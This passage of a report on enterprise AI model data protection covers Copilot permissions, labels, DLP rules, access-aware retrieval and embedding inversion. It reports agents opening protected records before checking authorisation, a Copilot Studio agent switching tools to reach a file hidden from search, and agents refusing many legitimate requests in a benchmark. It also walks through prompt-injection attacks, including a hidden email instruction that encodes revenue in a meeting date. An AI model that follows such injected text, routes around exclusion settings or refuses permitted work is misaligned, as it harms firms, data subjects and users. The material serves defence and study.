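The 5 percent could also mean two things. The fence might fail at random in one attack out of 20, or there might be a 5 percent chance that it has a permanent hole that lets every attack through. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the firm may lose all its records in the first successful attack, and the fence won't help in later attacks either. A firm that could not survive losing all 100,000 records shouldn't judge a fence by expected loss alone.

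### What the assistant can no longer do

Sensitive data is often what makes an assistant useful. A sales manager who asks what the firm promised a customer needs an assistant that can open the contract. Brodt and colleagues rate defences by how much they restrict the system, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They say detectors that inspect incoming text have little effect on usability, but these only make an attack less likely to succeed. Processing outside text with a separate model can prevent attacks, but they consider it restrictive and expensive to build. They are more optimistic about placing a layer of software between the model and sensitive data, which they say users would barely notice, although it needs constant maintenance.

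How much isolation disrupts work depends on which data the firm fences off. Staff may ask about customers' orders every hour and about sick notes almost never, so excluding the sick notes removes a serious risk with little disruption. The decision is harder for records that are both sensitive and in daily use. If the restrictions are too strict, employees may copy files into a consumer chatbot to get their work done, and the firm then has no control over that data.

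Ring-fencing company data can also make an assistant acceptable to a company that would otherwise do without one. In 2025, Gruss said that every large company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into real use. After CoSnitch, Varonis recommends that companies review which applications are connected to Copilot and remove those that nobody needs, but it doesn't advise them to stop using Copilot.

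### Attacks that aim at actions

Counting records does not help against an attacker who wants the assistant to take an action rather than reveal data. Data theft is an outcome in 20 of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues list. Other outcomes include running the attacker's code, transferring money and changing what the assistant tells its user. In one demonstration, a malicious calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate devices in the victim's home. In another, a coding assistant inserted a hidden weakness into software, and the change passed human review.

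At the example firm, an outsider might get the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the outsider's own. This requires access to only one record, so a fence that reduces the reachable records from 100,000 to 5,000 may make no difference. The outsider could also have the assistant write to colleagues from the victim's account, in the victim's style. A fence might make those messages less convincing by withholding private details, but it would not stop them.

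The same reasoning applies to limiting the assistant's actions. If the assistant can pay any account, an attack could take all the money the firm has in the bank. If separate software allows payments only to accounts that an employee has already approved, and only up to a daily limit, the firm knows the most it can lose in a day, even if it doesn't know how the next attack will work.

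## Permissions, labels and exclusion lists

A company that buys an assistant can't redesign it, so it has to work with the vendor's settings. Microsoft documents the settings for Microsoft 365 Copilot in detail. Ordinary software outside the model enforces them, but each setting covers only some of the ways Copilot can reach a file. Suppose the example firm wants to keep its salary files out of Copilot.

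### Old permissions and oversharing

Microsoft runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it. This basic limit needs no setup, but any mistake in those permissions also applies to the assistant.

Oversharing means giving people access to files they don't need. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) lists the usual causes as sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. In the sketch it describes, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems were built assuming enough friction would deter curious employees, but this doesn't hold for agents.

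The problem is older than Copilot. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025), Microsoft's Delve app caused an upheaval by showing employees sensitive documents. Careless permissions, usually set for a whole site at once, were at fault rather than Delve, because they had made the documents available.

Suppose the example firm has 200 employees and 300 salary records, and someone once opened the salary folder to all staff although only four people need it. If *R(u)* is the set of records that user *u* may read and *N(u)* the set that *u* needs, one measure of oversharing is

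$$O = \sum_u |R(u) \setminus N(u)|$$

Here, 196 × 300 gives 58,800 pairs of a person and a record that the person can open but doesn't need to. Correcting the permissions on one folder removes all of these pairs.

Oversharing also makes an outside attacker's work easier. An attacker who wants salary data can go through the assistant of any of the 200 people who can open the folder, instead of having to reach one of the four who would have access under correct permissions.

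SharePoint's restricted access control setting limits a site to the members of one group. Microsoft says it keeps everyone else out, even if they had earlier permissions or a shared link. If the firm applied it to the salary site, 196 employees would lose access to the files, both through Copilot and directly, but the assistants of the group's four members could still read everything there.

### Hiding a whole site

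Correcting years of permissions takes time, and Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery as a stopgap. When an administrator turns it on for a SharePoint site, the site's files stop appearing in organisation-wide search and in Copilot's search once the setting reaches the search index. This can take more than a week for a site with over 500,000 items, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. The setting can't cover OneDrive, where employees keep their own files.

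The setting does not change permissions, so anyone who could open a file before still can. A search from within the site also still finds it. Until the summer of 2026, Copilot could still return files from a restricted site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was ending this exception and removing the Copilot button from restricted sites.

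Agents may still get around Restricted Content Discovery. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a test in which Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov restricted a site containing two Word documents and then searched for a distinctive keyword. Organisation-wide search and Copilot Chat found nothing. They then asked an agent built in Copilot Studio, with the site set as one of its sources. Its searches by keyword and by meaning failed, as did several variations. The agent then switched to a tool that lists files by their properties, sorted the site's files by date, found the document and summarised it.

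The test account was allowed to open the file, so the agent did not bypass any permission. This was a single test in one organisation, and the testers did not try it on a site open to all staff. But companies use the setting for that kind of site, and nothing in the test suggests the agent would have behaved differently there. A firm with its own agents should assume that each tool is a separate way to find a file.

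Microsoft is also retiring Restricted SharePoint Search, a stricter alternative that turns off organisation-wide search and lets administrators list up to 100 sites that searches may still use. Directions on Microsoft (2024), in a note updated in July 2026, says Microsoft already blocks new installations and will withdraw the feature by 31 January 2027. A hundred sites is too few for a large company, but an allow-list fails more safely than an exclusion list. If someone creates a site for a redundancy plan without telling IT, an allow-list keeps it out of searches, whereas Restricted Content Discovery doesn't hide it until an administrator adds it to the exclusion list.

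### Labels and the right to copy text

Sensitive files are often scattered across many sites, so companies also mark individual files with sensitivity labels. A label does only what the company has configured it to do. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled Highly Confidential even though no Copilot rule applies to that label.

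The firm can set a label to encrypt a file and attach usage rights, which define what each person may do after opening it. Copilot needs both the VIEW right, which lets someone read the text, and the EXTRACT right, which lets them copy it. According to Microsoft, an employee with only VIEW can read the file but cannot use Copilot on it, and Copilot can refer to the file only with a link.

Two details can undo this protection. Microsoft's default permission level for an encrypting label includes EXTRACT, so a firm that accepts the default encrypts its files without excluding Copilot. Whoever encrypts a file also always keeps every right to it. If the head of personnel encrypts the salary file, their own assistant can still read its contents, even if other people's assistants no longer can.

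Double Key Encryption closes both gaps. Opening a file takes two keys, and the firm keeps one of them on a service it runs. Microsoft alone cannot decrypt the file, and Copilot does not return it in searches or work on it when it is open. Because the firm has to keep the key service running, this encryption probably makes sense only for a small number of files.

A less drastic label setting, BlockContentAnalysisServices, stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending a file's contents to Microsoft for analysis, which prevents Copilot from working on the file in those programs. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) explains that administrators can set it only by typing commands, because it doesn't appear in the normal settings pages. The setting also disables text predictions and some other features.

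The check happens in the Office program, so it may not protect the file elsewhere. Microsoft's documentation, as Bertram quotes it, states that the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* found that Copilot Chat listed such documents but could not reveal their contents, because it lacked the right to extract them. This suggests that the label's encryption protected the text, so a firm that uses the setting without encryption may not get the same result.

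### The DLP policy for Copilot

A data loss prevention (DLP) policy can exclude labelled items without encrypting them. For example, an administrator can write a rule that Copilot must not process anything labelled Confidential. Copilot's search still finds these items and can list them among the sources of an answer, but Copilot does not use their contents.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test using a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". When asked about the project, Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Even that reply confirms that the project exists. Similarly, if the example firm stores a file called "Redundancies in the Leeds office", an employee in Leeds could infer from the title alone that jobs there may be at risk.

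In Word, Excel and PowerPoint, the check runs when the user opens the file, so if someone adds a label while working on a document, Microsoft enforces the rule only from the next time it is opened. The rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, so a contract negotiated by email in 2024 stays available even if the firm labels it. In June 2026, the documentation limited file protection to files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announces that protection will extend to Office files stored anywhere, including on an employee's own computer.

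The policy also cannot scan files that a user attaches to a prompt, so an employee with permission to download the salary file can drag it into the chat and ask for a summary. Other DLP rules check what the user types and can stop Copilot from answering a prompt that contains a card number, or from sending that prompt to a web search.

Most importantly, the exclusion rule does not protect a sensitive file that nobody has labelled. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a new rule that would exclude unlabelled files and emails from answers in Copilot Cowork if its software has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the rule will arrive in January 2027.

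A new policy may also start working later than an administrator expects. According to Microsoft's documentation, changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) reports tests in which some policies took far longer. The firm should therefore repeat something like the Project Bunny test before telling staff that their files are protected.

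### Where a label has no effect

Microsoft lists several places in Microsoft 365 where Copilot ignores labels, which employees may not expect. Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats, so if a manager discusses salaries in the chat of a labelled meeting, Copilot can repeat the discussion without showing the label. In a calendar invitation, the label applies to the text but not to the date or the names of the people invited.

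Labels on a team or a site don't pass to the items inside it. The example firm could label its personnel team Confidential and still have hundreds of unlabelled messages there, which a rule based on labels would miss. Copilot also cannot read labels that another organisation has applied, such as the label on a confidential draft from a law firm.

Copilot Chat also does not recognise labels or encryption on data that it gets from outside Microsoft 365 through plugins and connectors, though Microsoft points out that such data rarely has labels anyway. Label rules therefore won't protect a customer database that the example firm connects to Copilot. The firm can only rely on the database's own permissions or disconnect it.

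Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions for a whole Teams channel, has weaker checks. The DLP policy cannot stop it from summarising labelled files. The agent checks whether the person asking has the right to extract the text, but not whether everyone else in the channel does. If the head of personnel asks it about a salary file, colleagues who cannot open the file may see the answer. Microsoft shows the person asking a warning about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

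### The failure of January 2026

For several weeks in early 2026, the DLP policy failed even where Microsoft said it applied. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled Confidential although the customer had set up a policy to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324, which is the number of a service notice to administrators, not a CVE.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. By 10 February Microsoft was deploying a fix across its servers, which it expected to finish by 24 February. The policy therefore failed some customers for at least 20 days, and the fault had presumably existed for some time before anyone reported it.

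The affected customers may have included the UK's National Health Service. According to a BBC report reprinted by Ada Derana, the notice appeared on a support site for NHS workers in England, and part of it implied that the NHS had been affected. The NHS said that any processed emails would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

A Microsoft spokesperson made a similar argument to Windows Report, saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). The company acknowledged that Copilot was meant to exclude protected content, but said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact".

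The first part of the statement is plausible, since the emails were in the user's own folders. But it only addresses permissions, which already stop employees from reading each other's mail. This policy is meant to keep data from Copilot even when the user is allowed to see it. The claim that the policies remained intact is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own advisory, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* (2026), which said that Copilot was summarising emails although "a DLP policy is configured". The rules were presumably still in place, but Copilot was not following them.

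Microsoft's assurance about authorised users also doesn't rule out access by outsiders. EchoLeak needed only the victim's own access, so while the policy was failing, a similar attack could have reached labelled messages that the victim's company believed it had excluded. There is no evidence that this happened.

Microsoft described the emails as written by the user. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that the Sent Items folder presumably contains whole threads, including other people's messages. For example, a lawyer's confidential advice could have been in a thread below the user's one-line thank-you.

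The size of the failure is also unknown. Microsoft did not say how many customers were affected, and TechInformed (2026) notes that public copies of the incident notice did not include when the defect was introduced or how many emails Copilot had processed. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the fault had always existed or was introduced by a later change. This matters to a company deciding whether to examine a month of Copilot's answers or a year's.

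Microsoft attributed the incident to a coding error affecting two folders, in an application where the policy was supposed to work. Petri blames the uneven way Microsoft's applications enforce labels. Enforcement is uneven, but a customer who had read all the documentation would still have expected the emails in those folders to be excluded. As Microsoft 365 for IT Pros remarked, confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so it should have been an obvious folder to test.

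Companies can run that test themselves. The example firm could put labelled messages about invented projects in several folders, ask Copilot about them every week, and raise an alarm if it reveals any of their contents. The firm could then find a similar fault without waiting for the vendor, though the test would not prevent one.

### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

In June 2026, Microsoft began previewing a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using, summarising or citing emails from senders outside the organisation. Microsoft presents it partly as a defence against prompt injection. If the rule works as described, it keeps outsiders' emails out of Copilot's context, which would have stopped both EchoLeak and ReLeak at the first step.

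The software compares the sender's domain with a list of the company's own domains and does not check the message's content. A supplier's email would presumably pass the check if a colleague forwarded it, as would mail from an employee's account that an attacker has taken over. The rule also doesn't cover outside text in shared files or on web pages.

With the rule on, the sales manager can no longer ask Copilot what a customer wrote. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the rule is off by default, and this drawback may be why. Microsoft has postponed general release from July 2026 to January 2027, and then to June 2027.

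The table compares Copilot's main controls.

| Control | Where the check runs | What it keeps from Copilot | What remains available |
|---|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Search | Files the user may not open | Every file the user may open, including overshared ones |
| Restricted access control | SharePoint site | The whole site, for anyone outside a chosen group | The whole site, for members of the group |
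| Restricted Content Discovery | Organisation-wide search | Files on chosen sites | Files found from within the site, and in one test by an agent |
| Label that encrypts without EXTRACT | Usage rights on the file | The file's contents | A link, and the contents for whoever encrypted the file |
| Double Key Encryption | Key service run by the firm | The whole file | Nothing |
| BlockContentAnalysisServices | Office programs | Contents in those programs | The file in Teams and Copilot Chat |
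| DLP rule for labels | Copilot, before it uses an item; Office programs, when a file opens | Contents of labelled items | Titles in citations, uploaded files, emails from before 2025, unlabelled files |
| DLP rule for outside email (preview) | Sender's domain | Emails from outside | Outside text in forwarded mail, files and web pages |

### Other vendors' assistants

Google's Gemini also searches a company's Workspace files with the permissions of the person asking. Companies can encrypt files with keys that Google does not hold, which keeps the contents from Gemini much as Double Key Encryption keeps them from Copilot. In the business versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, administrators choose which outside services employees may connect, and ChatGPT is meant to retrieve only what the employee could already see there. Any of these products can therefore expose the contents of an overshared salary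 folder.

### How common oversharing is

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot, according to John. The admission is credible because, although Microsoft has an interest in selling tools that address the problem, it also has an interest in not frightening customers away from Copilot. Microsoft does not say how many companies have the problem or how many files are involved. Bargury told John that Zenity, which sells software for monitoring agents, had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have seen it, but he gave no number either.

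Some of the figures in circulation are not measurements. A guide from the consultancy EPC Group discusses what would follow if 85 percent of content had no label, and readers could easily mistake that hypothetical figure for a finding of the firm's audits. EPC Group says it has audited labels in more than 700 organisations that use Microsoft 365, and describes a consistent gap between setting up labels and enforcing them. That would be a large sample, although companies that hire a consultancy to audit their labels are probably not typical.

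Oversharing is hard to measure accurately because no system records which files each employee needs. Software can count the files that every employee may open, but that total includes both the canteen menu and the salary list. Someone has to define which files are sensitive, and a vendor that uses a broad definition will find more oversharing. A useful survey would state its definition, choose companies that had not already come to the vendor for help, and count how many people could open each sensitive file.

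It is equally hard to tell how many companies use the controls. John cites Microsoft's own data showing that more than 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies have active agents built with simple development tools. A company with a single agent would count towards that figure, which doesn't show whether anyone restricted what the agents can read.

Licensing limits which companies can use the DLP rule for labelled files. Bertram explains that the rule requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on, so a company with Copilot and the cheaper E3 licence cannot use it without paying more. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros put the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million in February 2026 and argued that every organisation with such seats should use the rule. Some of these organisations don't have the required licence, and those that do still have to label their files.

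## Retrieving only what the asker may read

A company that builds its own assistant can check permissions inside the search, before any text reaches the model. This check is needed because search software ranks passages by how well they match the question, typically using cosine similarity, regardless of who is asking. If a warehouse clerk at the example firm asks how overtime pay works, the closest match may be a letter about a colleague's overtime claim.

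Arceo and Narsing call this the gap between relevance and authorisation. They define secure retrieval as returning only the documents in the set

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \wedge\ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

Here *D* is the whole store, *q* the question, *u* the user, *θ* the minimum relevance and *P* the access policy. A document has to meet the minimum relevance, and the policy has to allow the user to read it. The formula doesn't specify when the software should apply the policy, and the timing affects both security and the quality of the answers.

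### Before, during or after the search

The easiest method to build is to search everything and then remove what the user isn't allowed to read. Suppose the search returns the five top-ranked passages for the clerk's question, four from letters to other employees and one from the staff handbook. The filter removes the letters, so the model has to answer from the handbook passage alone. The search missed four other useful passages that the clerk is allowed to read because they ranked 8th or lower.

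Fetching more passages helps, but the number needed can be large. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate it with an inflation factor. With *R(u)* again standing for what user *u* may read, the factor is

$$\lambda = \left\lceil \frac{|D|}{|R(u)|} \right\rceil$$

For a clerk who may read 500 of 100,000 passages, λ is 200. The search would have to fetch about 1,000 passages to find five that the clerk may read, if the permitted ones are spread evenly through the ranking. Arceo and Narsing measured recall, the share of the relevant passages that the search finds, when the software fetched only five times as many passages as it needed. Recall was 100 percent in a store of 100 passages, 10 percent with 1,000 and 0.2 percent with 50,000.

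Late filtering is also riskier. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. "Exposed" presumably means that the text left the store, not that users saw it, but one faulty filter would then let it reach the model. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy Conductor* that ranking restricted documents before checking permissions can also leak information. For example, if most searches give five results but "redundancies" gives only one, the clerk can guess that the firm is hiding something.

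Checking only the finished answer is even weaker. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected source. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from one model.

The alternative is to filter during the search, which engineers call predicate pushdown. The store keeps access tags with each passage, and the search considers only passages whose tags match the user. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, databases that support this method kept perfect recall at every size. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), complex policies are hard to express as tags, and changing a policy means rewriting the tags on every passage it affects.

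A company can also build a separate index for each tenant or role, so that a search can't return another group's passages. This separates the groups most strongly, but documents that several groups share need a copy in each index. In an example with three roles, Han and colleagues calculate that separate indexes take 1.5 times the storage of a single one, or 1.2 times if the software copies only some of the shared groups of documents. They find that separate indexes work best for users who may read a small part of the store, while a single filtered index is more efficient for users who may read most of it.

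| Arrangement | What the clerk's search returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | One passage, once the filter has removed four | Restricted text leaves the store, and useful passages further down go missing |
| Filter during the search | The five best passages the clerk may read | Policy changes require new tags on many passages |
| Separate indexes | The five best passages in the clerk's own index | Shared documents need several copies |

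The methods can be combined. The example system in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* filters both during and after the search, and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate index. The example firm could do the same with its personnel files.

Databases need finer checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends checking whether the user may see the person or company in question, the business area, and each field of the record. The software should do this before running the query, and before asking the user which of several matches they meant. Otherwise, a question about "the Schmidt settlement" could produce a list of everyone named Schmidt who has one. Some systems also follow links from one record to the next. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks permissions again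 at every link.

### The Red Hat tests

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, built access checks into OGX, an open-source framework for running agents. When a document enters the store, OGX tags each passage with its owner's attributes, such as team, project and role. When a user asks a question, OGX compares these tags with the user's attributes and refuses access unless a rule permits it. It first checks whether the user may search the collection, then checks each passage found. Because only permitted text enters the context, all tenants can share the same models, so a company with *N* tenants and *M* models runs *M* model services instead of *N* × *M*.

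The test system had three invented tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, with 100 documents each. The researchers ran 300 probes in each configuration, in which a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. Between 98 and 100 percent of the probes returned another tenant's data without access checks, and none did with them.

The rate without checks is so high because the probes asked for the other tenant's documents, making those documents the most relevant results. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions leak. In a separate benchmark, with artificial vectors that made different tenants' documents look very similar, 52 percent of queries leaked. Liu and colleagues cite another study, in which only 0.2 percent of 1,000 queries leaked before the database began enforcing permissions on each row. The rate without checks varies widely with the data and the questions,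 but in both studies the checks reduced leakage between tenants to zero.

Arceo and Narsing also tried 90 prompts designed to get around the system's restrictions, for instance by claiming a different role or asking for a debugging mode. Without checks, 62 to 80 percent of the prompts retrieved another tenant's data, depending on the configuration. None did with checks in place, because the checks don't take the prompt into account.

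The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it to confirm the user's identity. The model took 3 to 7 seconds through a commercial service, or about 450 milliseconds on the researchers' own hardware. Removing other tenants' passages also raised the share of relevant passages among the first five from 20 to 43 percent.

Running the agent on the server slowed the system much more, adding about 3 seconds per request and roughly halving the number of requests it could handle under heavy load. The checks also stopped every leak when the agent ran on the user's side, but a tampered program there could skip them. A company that trusts all its tenants might reasonably accept that risk for the extra speed.

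The guarantee holds only if the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, the ownership tags are correct and stay unchanged, and the database applies its filters faithfully. The tests used clean, invented data, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often a real company's tags are wrong. Liu and colleagues report that some defences for linked records became vulnerable when 5 to 10 percent of the tags were randomly wrong.

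### Letting a model decide

Tagging thousands of old documents is tedious, so a company may want a model to do it. Thornton and colleagues tested this with the records of an invented clinic, using 105 documents and 24 people, for 2,520 possible requests. A program that applied fixed rules made the intended decision every time when people had written the labels. The researchers then had six models write the labels, in seven configurations. The models judged a document's sensitivity correctly in 78 to 86 percent of cases, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of roles allowed to read it in only 23 percent.

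Labelling the same documents five times with an identical request also changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration, so a nurse's access to a file might depend on which run the clinic had kept. On 214 cases drawn from court decisions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8 percent of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits. Labelling is difficult partly because a document's text often doesn't show who should have access; a sick note, for example, doesn't list the staff who need to read it.

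A model can also check each request as it arrives. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built a system that compares the question with a plain-language description of the user's role and checks the answer before the user sees it. They tested it on data from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons because real company data is rarely available for research. The data consisted of 603 spell descriptions, each tagged with the types of character that may use the spell, such as wizards or clerics. The system was supposed to refuse 261 of the 389 test questions.

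With the best of four models, ARBITER was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a fixed filter that checked the user's role against the tags. The gap in security was wider, since the published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions and the fixed filter about 5. Each wrongly refused more than 30 of the 128 permitted questions.

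The comparison is not entirely fair to either system. Some of the fixed filter's failures occurred because the model answered questions about the game from its training data, which would not contain a private salary letter. But the filter also had accurate tags, which many companies lack. ARBITER's advantage is that an administrator can change a role by rewriting its description, though Lorenzo and colleagues accept that the system's error rate may be too high where a company needs absolute guarantees.

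ARBITER used small open models that newer ones have overtaken. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 configurations of more recent models as agents in simulated companies. Each task came in two versions with the same request, which the company's records showed to be authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. An agent passed a pair only if it completed the authorised version and did no harm in the unauthorised one. The best configuration passed 59.8 percent of the pairs.

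Google's two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorised versions, while OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 configurations refused between 31.8 and 45.2 percent of legitimate requests. Across all models, 78.3 percent of violations came from opening a protected record before checking whether it was allowed. In only 9.3 percent of violations, an agent decided wrongly after gathering enough evidence.

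Zhao and Lin kept tasks partly because models found them hard, so agents would probably do better on everyday requests. Agents also did much better when the instructions named the checks to carry out. On 12 tasks that restricted what the agent could read, this raised the four models' pass rates from 31 to 86 percent to between 97 and 100 percent. However, a company that can name a check can often program it into ordinary software, which will perform it every time. Models are more useful for finding the evidence a rule depends on, such as whether a customer has consented. Zhao and Lin regard a model's judgement as an addition to technical enforcement, not a substitute for it.

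### Conversations with several readers

The condition for safe retrieval covers only the asker's permissions, but other people may read what the assistant writes. *Position*, a paper by Microsoft researchers (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack that exploits this. Bob, an outsider, emails Alice to arrange a meeting. A hidden instruction in the email makes her assistant look up a project's revenue and suggest a date that encodes it. If the revenue is $7 million, the draft reply proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends the reply, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

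Every permission check succeeds, because Alice may read the revenue figure. A filter that looks for financial data in outgoing mail would find only a date. Reviewing the draft doesn't help either, because Alice has no reason to suspect that the date means anything.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that software should use a document only if everyone involved in the exchange may read it. For a set of participants *U*, the permitted documents are

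$$\bigcap_{u \in U} R(u)$$

If Bob is an outsider, he may read little beyond what is already public. Alice can approve further documents when she reviews the draft. If the assistant sends replies on its own, the software has to leave those documents out.

This stops Bob's attack without anyone having to recognise the hidden instruction. It would also stop an assistant in a shared channel from revealing a salary file to colleagues who can't open it. But a sales assistant could not quote a customer a price from an internal list without somebody's approval, and an employee who sees approval requests all day may start approving them without reading them.

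The same problem arises with an assistant's memory. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) describes a system that stores each remembered item with a list of the people who were present. The system uses an item in a later conversation only if everyone there is on that list. The assistant can therefore use something from a group chat with Alice and Bob when it talks to Bob alone, but not something from a private chat with Alice. If the system cannot work out who is present, it uses only public items.

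### Models trained on company documents

Retrieval leaves documents in a store, where software can check permissions at every request. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a company's own documents, which puts some of their content into the model. Bhatt and colleagues point out that filters for sensitive data can't detect whether an answer comes from a training document that the user isn't allowed to read. Even a paraphrase can reveal a confidential policy. Adding noise during training, called differential privacy, limits what the model reveals about individual records. But protecting everything the personnel department has written would take so much noise that the model would be of little use.

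Bhatt and colleagues check permissions before training. A person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training data. The company therefore has to choose a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. Mathematicians call this a biclique, and finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. As a shortcut, the researchers take each access list that occurs in the company, collect all the documents that everyone on it may read, and add anyone else who may read them all. They then choose the combination with the most person-document pairs.

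Suppose all 200 employees of the example firm may read 10,000 general documents, and 20 salespeople may also read 2,000 contracts. A model for everyone gives 200 × 10,000, or 2 million, pairs of employees and documents, while a model for the sales team gives 20 × 12,000, or 240,000. The method would choose the model for everyone, although the sales team might gain far more from one also trained on the contracts. An administrator can avoid this by naming the sales team as the intended users.

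Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets large customers train models on their own data. Permission changes are harder to handle with a trained model than with retrieval. If a salesperson moves to the warehouse, a search can apply the new permissions at the next question, but a trained model still contains the contracts it was trained on. The firm therefore has to withdraw that employee's access to the whole model.

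### What stored embeddings reveal

Permission checks in the search don't protect against someone who copies the index itself. The index stores embeddings, which companies have sometimes treated as harmless because they are only lists of numbers. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested how much of the original text an attacker can rebuild from them. One model guesses the text from its embedding. The software then computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer. This step is repeated up to five times. The attacker needs the stolen embeddings and access to the model that produced them, and anyone can buy access to a commercial model.

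With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the attack exactly rebuilt 47.4 percent of health-related prompts and 24.5 percent of general prompts, not counting differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces. The health prompts may have been easier because many used similar phrases. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, so these figures don't apply to a page-long contract, but an attacker may need only a name and a diagnosis.

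In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) recovered 25.5 percent of personal names and 46.4 percent of places from the embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies. They rebuilt almost nothing from real intensive care notes, which are full of medical shorthand. A model trained on such notes might do better.

The researchers were working with deleted records. In ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, deleting 500 records only hid them from searches, and all 500 vectors stayed in the index file. Copies can also survive in backups. At the example firm, a redundancy plan could stay partly readable long after someone had deleted it. To prevent this, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when a record is due for deletion. This reduced recovery to zero, and 500 deletions took 2.5 milliseconds. The method fails if the key can be recovered, as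 it could after an ordinary deletion in the SQLite database.

Other defences try to disguise vectors while keeping them searchable. Adding noise makes them harder to invert, but can make searches less accurate. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains why multiplying every vector by a secret number fails. For any positive number *s*,

$$\frac{s v}{\lVert s v \rVert} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

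so an attacker can remove the secret by scaling each vector to length 1. Encryption that preserves the distances between vectors did better in a test that Liu and colleagues cite, reducing a score for the similarity between rebuilt and original text from 83 to 12.

Attacks are also getting easier. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a method that needs only the ability to query the embedding model, without special training or leaked pairs of texts and vectors.

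Often a thief would not need any of these methods, because retrieval systems usually also have to keep the original passages to give to the model. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval and found none that discussed protecting this stored text. A company should therefore guard the index and its backups as strictly as the documents.

### An attacker with the victim's permissions

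Perfect permission checks stop one user from reading another's files through the assistant, but they don't stop attacks like EchoLeak or Bob's, in which the assistant follows a hidden instruction using the victim's own permissions. The user *u* in the condition for safe retrieval is still the victim, no matter who wrote the instruction.

The 90 prompts in the Red Hat tests don't contradict this. They came from a user trying to reach another tenant's data, so that user's permissions limited what the search could return. When an outsider attacks by email, the search runs with the permissions of the person reading the email.

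As Bhatt and colleagues state it, their rule covers the people taking part in a conversation, and the outsider in EchoLeak was not one of them. The rule would help if the software also counted the author of every retrieved email as a participant, because the assistant could then combine an outsider's email only with documents that the outsider may read.

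## Redaction, placeholders and private hosting

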